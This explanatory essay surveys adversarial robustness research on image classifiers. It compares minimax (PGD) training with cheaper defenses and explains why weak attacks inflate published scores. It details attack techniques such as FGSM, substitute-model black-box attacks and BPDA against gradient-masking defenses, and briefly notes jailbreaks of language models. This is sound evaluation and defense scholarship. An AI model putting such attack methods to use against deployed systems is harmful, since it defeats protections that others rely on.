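# Why Cheap Defenses Sometimes Outscore Minimax Training in Published Robustness Results

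## What a robustness score measures and what minimax training does

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers and, more recently, in language models. Minimax training is the best-established way to achieve it. At every training step, an attack searches for the most damaging version of each input, and the model learns from those versions instead of the originals. This makes training take several times as much computation. For over a decade, papers have proposed defenses that need less computation, and many reported higher robustness scores than minimax training. Most of those scores fell sharply once someone designed an attack for the specific defense.

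### Adversarial examples, threat models and datasets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The same altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones with different layers or different training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to the human eye.

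A threat model states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may do, and what the attacker may change, with a numerical limit on the size of the change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a defense claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so testing a defense against them alone is less demanding.

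In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box one, the attacker cannot look inside and may have only a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker knows fully how the defense works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but not vice versa.

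The perturbation budget, written epsilon, caps the size of the change. Most of the image literature measures size with the infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels. If values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.5 is too large to be meaningful, because the attacker can turn any picture into a flat grey square and no classifier can beat guessing. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) used this limit to expose an impossible result. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely respect such a norm. They defend it because it is precise, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

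Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, 2021). CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. ImageNet is far larger, and its usual version has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The standard undefended networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet.

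In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, and it reached 95.01% accuracy on unmodified images. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%.

### The minimax objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

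$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\right]$$

Here x is an image with true label y, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximum, W, is the worst loss any permitted attacker could cause on that image. In the second line, the expectation 𝔼 averages these worst-case losses over the data, and the outer minimization is over the weights θ, to make that average as small as possible. Statisticians have used problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the same objective for image classifiers.

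Minimax training is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the loss stays small for every allowed change, then no allowed attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the guarantee depends on finding the true inner maximum, which nobody can do for a large network. Training instead uses an attack to approximate that maximum, and the approximation may not be close.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

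$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only its sign, and Π is the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack moves uphill on the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative loss.

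Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and add random noise within the budget to each one.
2. Run the batch forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to learn, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction, and clip any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original.
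4. Repeat the previous two operations until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Run the attacked images through the network once more, compute the gradient with respect to the weights this time, and change the weights so that the loss on these images falls.

The projection is needed because seven steps of 2 could move a pixel value by 14 levels, and the attack may change it by at most 8. If the original value is 120, the attack must keep it between 112 and 128. In one example, random noise starts the value at 117 and the gradient is positive at every step. The first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, and it remains there after the seventh.

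After each update, the old perturbations are no longer the worst ones for the new model. Minimax training therefore runs a new attack for the next batch, instead of adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data.

Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, is the justification for training on attacked images to lower the worst-case loss. For suitably smooth functions, the weight gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD is hard to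 beat among attacks that use gradients, but it doesn't rule out rare, much worse points that gradients never lead to.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, where an ordinary network keeps none. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Progress since then has been slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% at the same budget, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. A perfect score may be impossible at this budget. From a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label,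 so people don't give them that label either.

### What the inner loop costs

Each PGD step requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the whole network, and so does the weight update. Training against a K-step attack therefore requires K + 1 forward-backward pairs per batch, where ordinary training requires one. With seven steps, it takes roughly eight times as much compute.

Measured times come close to this. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary CIFAR-10 training and 5,418 minutes for the seven-step version, a factor of 6.9. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the slowdown at about N for N attack steps, leaving out the final pass. Bartoldson and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and got a factor of 9 for a ten-step attack, equivalent to 27 forward passes against 3 for ordinary training. Part of the saving is presumably that an attack step needs gradients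 only for the pixels, not the weights.

Mucsányi and colleagues treat K + 1 as a minimum, because the harder problem may also require more passes over the data. It also tends to require bigger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. The 74% model needed 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to classify pictures only 32 pixels wide. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier ImageNet projects that used 53 and 128 high-end graphics processors.

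*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that training on adversarial examples was at first impractical because the optimization in the inner loop took so much computation. There has therefore always been a good reason to look for a cheap defense, meaning one that takes much less computation to train or build than multi-step minimax training. Once trained, though, a minimax-trained model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size, while some cheap defenses shift computation from training to when the model is used.

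### Why a measured score can only flatter

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Papers almost never report it because almost nobody can compute it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and at a budget of 8/255 each can usually take 17 values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of one image.

What papers report is measured robustness, the accuracy left after the attacks they actually tried. Consider an image that survives those attacks. Perhaps no allowed change would fool the model on it. Or perhaps some change would, and the attack missed it. The score counts the image as a success either way. So, on any given set of test images,

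$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robust accuracy} + \text{gap}$$

where the gap is the share of images that have an adversarial example the attack failed to find. A share cannot be negative. As long as the attack obeys the threat model, measured robustness equals or exceeds robust accuracy and never falls below it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same quantity in terms of loss and call it the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, put it in terms of bounds: every evaluation gives an upper bound on robustness, loose if the attack is weak and tighter if it is strong.

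The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same weights. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and the two higher scores mostly reflect weaker attacks.

If an image counts as broken whenever any attack breaks it, adding an attack can never raise the score. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses this rule for AutoAttack, its bundle of four attacks and the source of the 74% figure above. Averaging over attacks hides a defense's weakness against the strongest ones. In a 2017 contest between attacks and defenses, the top defenses classified more than 90% of attacked images correctly, yet *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that no defense had a worst-case score above 53.6%.

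For small networks, the true value can be computed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote an MNIST classifier as a set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and used a solver to check every test image. At a budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the networks they studied on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. Even for good attacks on simple models, then, there was a gap between the attack's result and the true value.

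Attacks miss for several reasons, one of which applies even to a well-behaved model. Whether a label is right is a yes-or-no matter with no useful slope to follow, so attacks increase a substitute loss instead, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. In an invented example, an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over nine classes. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92, but "cat" is still the top class. A different change that left "cat" at 0.48 and raised "dog" to 0.52 would fool the model with a loss of only 0.73, but an attack that only maximizes loss would select the first change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that, even before any experiment is run, attacks of this kind can be expected to overestimate robustness. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also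 discusses the substitute loss in its analysis of evaluation error.

Researchers built and tuned the existing attacks on existing models, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so there is a good chance that those attacks will work badly on a new defense, whether or not it is robust.

### How the wrong defense wins

Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models by measured robustness. The figures are invented.

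| | Robust accuracy | Gap | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, minimax training | 45% | 2 points | 47% |
| Model B, cheap defense | 5% | 55 points | 60% |

Model B leads by 13 points, although model A withstands the worst case on nine times as many images. B scores higher because its gap is 53 points larger than A's, while its robust accuracy is 40 points lower. A better attack that closed half of each gap would leave A at 46% and B at 32.5%, putting A ahead. Uesato and colleagues saw such a reversal in 2018, when a stronger attack reduced one cheap defense's score from 75% to about 10% while minimax training stayed near 47%.

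A ranking by measured score therefore favors defenses with large gaps between measured and true robust accuracy, and fragile models have the most room for such a gap. The gap can't exceed the difference between a model's clean accuracy and its true robust accuracy. It is at most 42 points for a model with 87% clean and 45% robust accuracy, but it can reach 95 points for a model with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness.

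Minimax training has some protection here, because the model would have little to learn from if PGD could not find adversarial examples during training. The protection is only partial, since a network can in principle learn to defeat the particular attack it trains on. Uesato and colleagues checked for this with an attack that uses no gradients. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, but they called this evidence far from conclusive.

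Reporting only the best of several attempts makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers try several cheap defenses that are all truly 5% robust, with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 60 points (invented numbers again). To beat model A's 47%, a defense needs a gap above 42 points, which has a 30% chance of happening on any one attempt. The chance that at least one defense succeeds is 83% with five independent attempts and 99.9% with twenty. The best of the twenty will score about 62% on average. This can happen without any cheating, and the paper that reports the best defense contains no false numbers.

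Selection also happens at more than one stage. Researchers drop the variants that score badly and tune the ones that score well, often against the same attack throughout. Reviewers then choose among the papers. Carlini suggests that they find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a marginal gain. The case at hand supports this, since a leading security conference accepted a defense that reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every picture grey.

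Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse. If one picks the option with the best estimate, that estimate is probably too high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies this effect in decision rules that researchers choose using a model and then judge with model-based estimates. In that setting, spurious gains could survive even when the researchers trained the evaluation model on separate data. Robustness scores have a similar weakness. More test images reduce ordinary sampling error, but the same attack will keep missing the same kind of adversarial example on new images, so the inflated score will replicate.

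Only a better attack shrinks the gap, and the most informative one is usually an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the correction that adaptive testing brought to image classifiers is now reaching language models, where the attack is often a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developers meant it to refuse.

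## 2014 to 2017: the first cheap defenses and the arrival of minimax training

### Training against a single gradient step

Most of the cost of minimax training comes from the many steps of the inner attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed taking just one:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this single step would be the worst case, and further steps would add nothing. The paper argued that networks are close enough to linear for the single step to work, and that this near-linearity also makes them fragile. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, so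 tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

The training loss was an equal mix of the losses on clean and FGSM images. Training this way takes about a quarter as much computation as seven-step minimax training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left that error rate at 86% or more, so the direction of the change mattered.

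But the attack that measured the improvement was also the attack used in training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why that is a problem. Write δ₁ for the one-step perturbation, and W for the true worst-case loss, as before. Because δ₁ depends on the weights, training can make the loss on attacked images small in two ways:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_1, y) \approx W(\theta, x, y) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad L(\theta, x+\delta_1, y) \approx 0 \ll W(\theta, x, y)$$

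A model can reach the same training loss by becoming robust or by changing so that a single gradient step no longer leads to the worst case, even though the worst case is as bad as ever.

In an invented example, an image has one pixel, with value 0.50, and the attack budget is 0.10. The label flips at 0.40. If training puts a tiny bump in the loss just to the right of 0.50, the gradient at 0.50 points right. FGSM then moves the pixel to 0.60, where the label is unchanged, and misses the adversarial example at 0.40.

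Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme version of this on CIFAR-10. Their FGSM-trained network classified 90.3% of clean images correctly and 95.1% of FGSM images, so the attack made the images easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to exploit that. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. A ranking by FGSM accuracy alone would have put it 39 points ahead of the PGD-trained network, which scored 56.1% on FGSM images. The problem is milder with small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often close to linear over such short distances.

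### How transfer attacks exposed gradient masking

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues named this kind of failure gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though adversarial examples exist. The paper also showed how an attacker who can see only the target's predicted labels can get around this. The attacker collects a few images, queries the target for their labels, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then adds copies of the images, altered where the substitute is most sensitive, and repeats the labeling and training. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. Starting from 150 handwritten digits, this method fooled a commercially hosted classifier on 84.24% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

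Against a network trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15, direct FGSM at 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time and the substitute attack succeeded 71.25% of the time. Both attacks exceeded the training budget, so the network could be expected to fail on some images. But the substitute attack uses less information about the network, and an attacker with full access can always run it too. Since it succeeded more often, the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples.

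The substitute attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time against a network trained on input changes of size 0.3, when the attack used changes of the same size. The paper concluded that training on larger changes prevents the attack, but this was too optimistic. Tramèr and colleagues trained several MNIST networks at 0.3, and one had an error rate of 3.7% under a direct single-step attack but 29.3% on adversarial examples made for a different architecture.

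They found the same pattern in an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained against an FGSM variant that pushes images toward the least likely class. Both networks below had a clean error rate of 22.0%, and the budget was 16/256.

| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
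| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Examples made on another network fooled the ordinary network less often than direct ones, as expected, but they fooled the defended network more often. The third attack takes a random step out of the misleading region around the image before it computes a gradient, and this step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The attack also beat one that took two gradient steps, so the defended network's gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. The defended network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed the wrong way.

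A random step does not expose every such model. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network still scored 95.0% against this attack. Training with the random step did not solve the problem at the time either. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way scored over 90% against the attack used in training but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* later reported a form of single-step training with a random start that matched PGD training.

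Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to generate some of the training attacks from other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new model cannot distort. On ImageNet, this lowered one model's worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. When attackers had full access to the model, the random-step attack still worked about as well as before.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation masked gradients by a different route, through the last layer of the network. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities p. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used a version with a temperature T:

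$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature brings a network's output probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image. A sloppily written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on these soft labels, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is used. The soft labels were meant to make the network smoother around its training images. The procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary training runs.

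Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with their own attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, up to 112 of the 784 in an MNIST image. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get every image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped FGSM.

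The defended network's gradients were so small that they should have been a warning. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues interpreted this as low sensitivity that training had built into the weights, but noted that the explanation needed more formal analysis.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane reason that attacks failed against defensive distillation. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST their average total size was 482, against 5.8 without distillation. Suppose two classes have logits of 500 and 0. At temperature 100 the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%. At temperature 1 the second probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which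 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope of each probability with respect to the logits is a product such as p(1 − p), so when every probability is rounded to 0 or 1, every slope is 0 and an attack that relies on these slopes gets no direction for changing the input.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the distilled network has the same adversarial examples at temperature 100 as at temperature 1. Switching to temperature 1 only makes them harder to find.

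An attacker can undo the switch by dividing the logits by T before computing gradients. Carlini and Wagner did this and made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation added security.

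*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) followed up with three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to the input. These attacks use the gap between the target class's logit and the largest other logit instead of probabilities, which flatten out when the network is confident.

| Attack | Dataset | Success, ordinary network | Success, distilled network |
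|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' original attack | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Papernot and colleagues' original attack | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Carlini and Wagner's modified attack | MNIST | 86% | 96.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's three later attacks | Both | 100% | 100% |

The later attacks that reached 100% success had no limit on the size of the change and tried to make it as small as possible, so the fair comparison is how large a change they needed. With a random target class on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average largest change to a pixel value from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about 3 to about 6 levels out of 255, but that is still within the usual limit of 8.

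*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* showed that FGSM examples crafted on a substitute model also transferred to distilled networks, whatever the distillation temperature T. FGSM run directly on a distilled network still failed after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later sorted gradient-hiding defenses into three types.

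### Detectors and combined defenses

Other researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject suspicious inputs. This looked easier because a detector needs only some property that adversarial examples have and natural images lack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested and consistently compared ten such schemes, which seven papers had proposed within about a year.

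Carlini and Wagner varied what the attacker knew. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker unaware of them. An attacker who knows about the detector can write a single loss that rewards both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. If the detector is a neural network, for example, the attacker can add its detection score to the classifier loss and minimize the sum by gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner chose a suitable loss for each scheme and broke all ten, both with full access to the model and without it. They concluded that the properties the detectors looked for were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Earlier attacks had produced images with those properties because nothing in their loss discouraged them.

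*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. It examined two defenses whose designers had picked the components to work well together, and a third that combined three independent components. An adaptive attacker beat every component and every combination with small changes to the image. Combining defenses helps only if the inputs that beat one tend not to beat the others, and an attacker who optimizes against all of them at once searches for inputs that beat them all.

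### Mądry and colleagues' case for a strong inner attack

Single-step training had the right objective but approximated its inner maximum so poorly that a model could do well in training without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues therefore used more computation to approximate that maximum, with projected gradient descent (PGD). They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which aims to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

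The MNIST network, trained against 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. An ordinary network scored 6.4% under FGSM. The trained network's accuracy fell gradually under stronger attacks, to 93.2% with 40 PGD steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

The 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a weaker test with only 20 steps, though other settings reportedly made no significant difference. Accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps of PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and 64.2% on adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network. Transferred attacks were therefore less effective than direct ones. The opposite had been true for models trained on single-step attacks, and this result is good evidence against gross gradient masking.

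The MNIST score is the less impressive of the two, despite being nearly twice as high. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so a network can discard small changes by thresholding. The robust network had learned to do this. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each one cut off pixel values below some level. When Mądry and colleagues built such tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Tramèr and colleagues instead rounded every pixel to black or white before an ordinary network saw it, and measured at most 11.4% error under a multi-step attack, about the same as minimax training. Rounding leaves little gradient for such an attack to follow, so that figure may overstate the defense's robustness. Both models were also brittle outside the threat model, and rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack cut their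 accuracy to 65%. No comparably simple trick was known for ImageNet.

Along with the paper, Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited anyone to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST they prepared a public network and a secret one. They hoped outside attacks would measure robustness more accurately.

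## 2018: defenses that hid their gradients

By the end of 2017, PGD and similar multi-step attacks were the usual test for a new defense, and a new group of defenses scored well on it. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses in papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and the ensemble training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed only black-box robustness.

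Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking that followed from their design, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The attacks could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

Each attack kept to the threat model of the paper it targeted, including the dataset and the perturbation budget. Almost any defense fails if the attacker may exceed that budget, so breaking it that way would not have refuted the paper's claim. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks covered every test image, and any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, they covered 1,000 random images, and only a randomly chosen wrong label counted, because mistaking one breed of dog for a similar one means little. The attacks took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

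### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

The networks trained on single-step attacks had learned to mislead those attacks. With obfuscated gradients, the defender introduces the obstacle to the attack, either intentionally or unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. The usual cause is an operation such as rounding, whose output stays constant and then jumps. Numerical errors can also cause it.

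A stochastic gradient changes between evaluations because the defense randomizes the network or the image each time. Changing the image in a direction that would fool the network under one random draw may have no effect under the next.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defense chains together many calculations, each taking the previous one's output as its input. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of the individual calculations. With 100 calculations, that product is about 0.00003 if each slope is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1, and a gradient of either size is of little use to an attacker.

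The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks. For thermometer encoding, it is the figure for the encoding without adversarial training.

| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of bits | Shattered | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
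| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images with unusual neighbors | Shattered | 0.015 | 2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
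| Minimax training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples from an earlier network | None found | 0.015 | 15% |

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from the older argument that networks are fragile because they are too linear. To break the linearity, they replaced every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of l bits:

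$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.62 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. As the pixel gets brighter, the bits switch on one after another, like mercury rising in a thermometer. The main CIFAR-10 networks used 16 levels, with thresholds 0.0625 apart. An attack that can change a value by at most 0.031, or 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, can therefore push it across at most one threshold. The encoding added only 0.08% to the number of weights.

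Ordinary PGD fails completely against such a network. The bits do not change between thresholds, so the gradient there is 0, and they jump at each threshold, where the gradient is undefined. PGD moves each value by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of 0 is 0, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

Buckman and colleagues knew this and designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For every pixel value, it weights each brightness level within the budget and feeds the network a weighted blend of the corresponding bit patterns. The blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the attack can follow a gradient. On CIFAR-10, it took seven steps and then picked the level with the largest weight for each pixel value. They also used LS-PGA as the inner attack for adversarial training.

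In the 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding*, an encoded network with ordinary training kept 50.50% accuracy under LS-PGA. This roughly matched the 50.0% Mądry and colleagues had reported against seven PGD steps, with roughly an eighth of the training computation. Adversarial training raised the encoded network's accuracy to 79.16%, which appeared to beat the best published result by 29 points.

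Athalye and colleagues attacked both networks with a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. To compute a gradient, software first runs the image forward through the network and then works backward through the layers, multiplying slopes. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the slope of the troublesome layer fⁱ with the slope of a smooth function g that behaves similarly:

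$$\text{forward: } f^i(x) \qquad\qquad \text{backward: } \nabla g(x) \text{ in place of } \nabla f^i(x), \quad \text{with } g \approx f^i$$

For thermometer encoding, they used

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

Rounding this function up gives the original bits. (The paper prints a rounding down, which must be a slip.) Its slope is 1 for every threshold below x and 0 for every threshold above it, so the attack's estimate of the gradient is the sum over the bits that are on:

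$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k\,:\,k/l < x} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

For the pixel value of 0.62, with ten levels and a budget of 0.031, the true slope is 0 because moving to 0.61 changes no bit. If the sum over the six bits that are on is negative, it suggests that a darker pixel would raise the loss, so the attack lowers the value in small steps. When the value reaches 0.60, the sixth bit switches off, and the network receives 1111100000 on the next forward pass. The estimate is crude, since it counts five bits that the attack can't change within this budget. But it only needs to be right more often than wrong, because the attack takes many steps over thousands of values.

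The attack was many times less effective when it also used the smooth function on the forward pass, probably because it was then searching for adversarial examples for a slightly different network.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Plain minimax training kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoded network with adversarial training went from about 30 points ahead to 17 behind, and the encoding had made the network worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, so that the network never learned to withstand a stronger one. Combining the encoding with adversarial training was also not a cheap defense, since it required a seven-step attack for every training batch. The encoding alone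 was cheap, but it added no measurable robustness.

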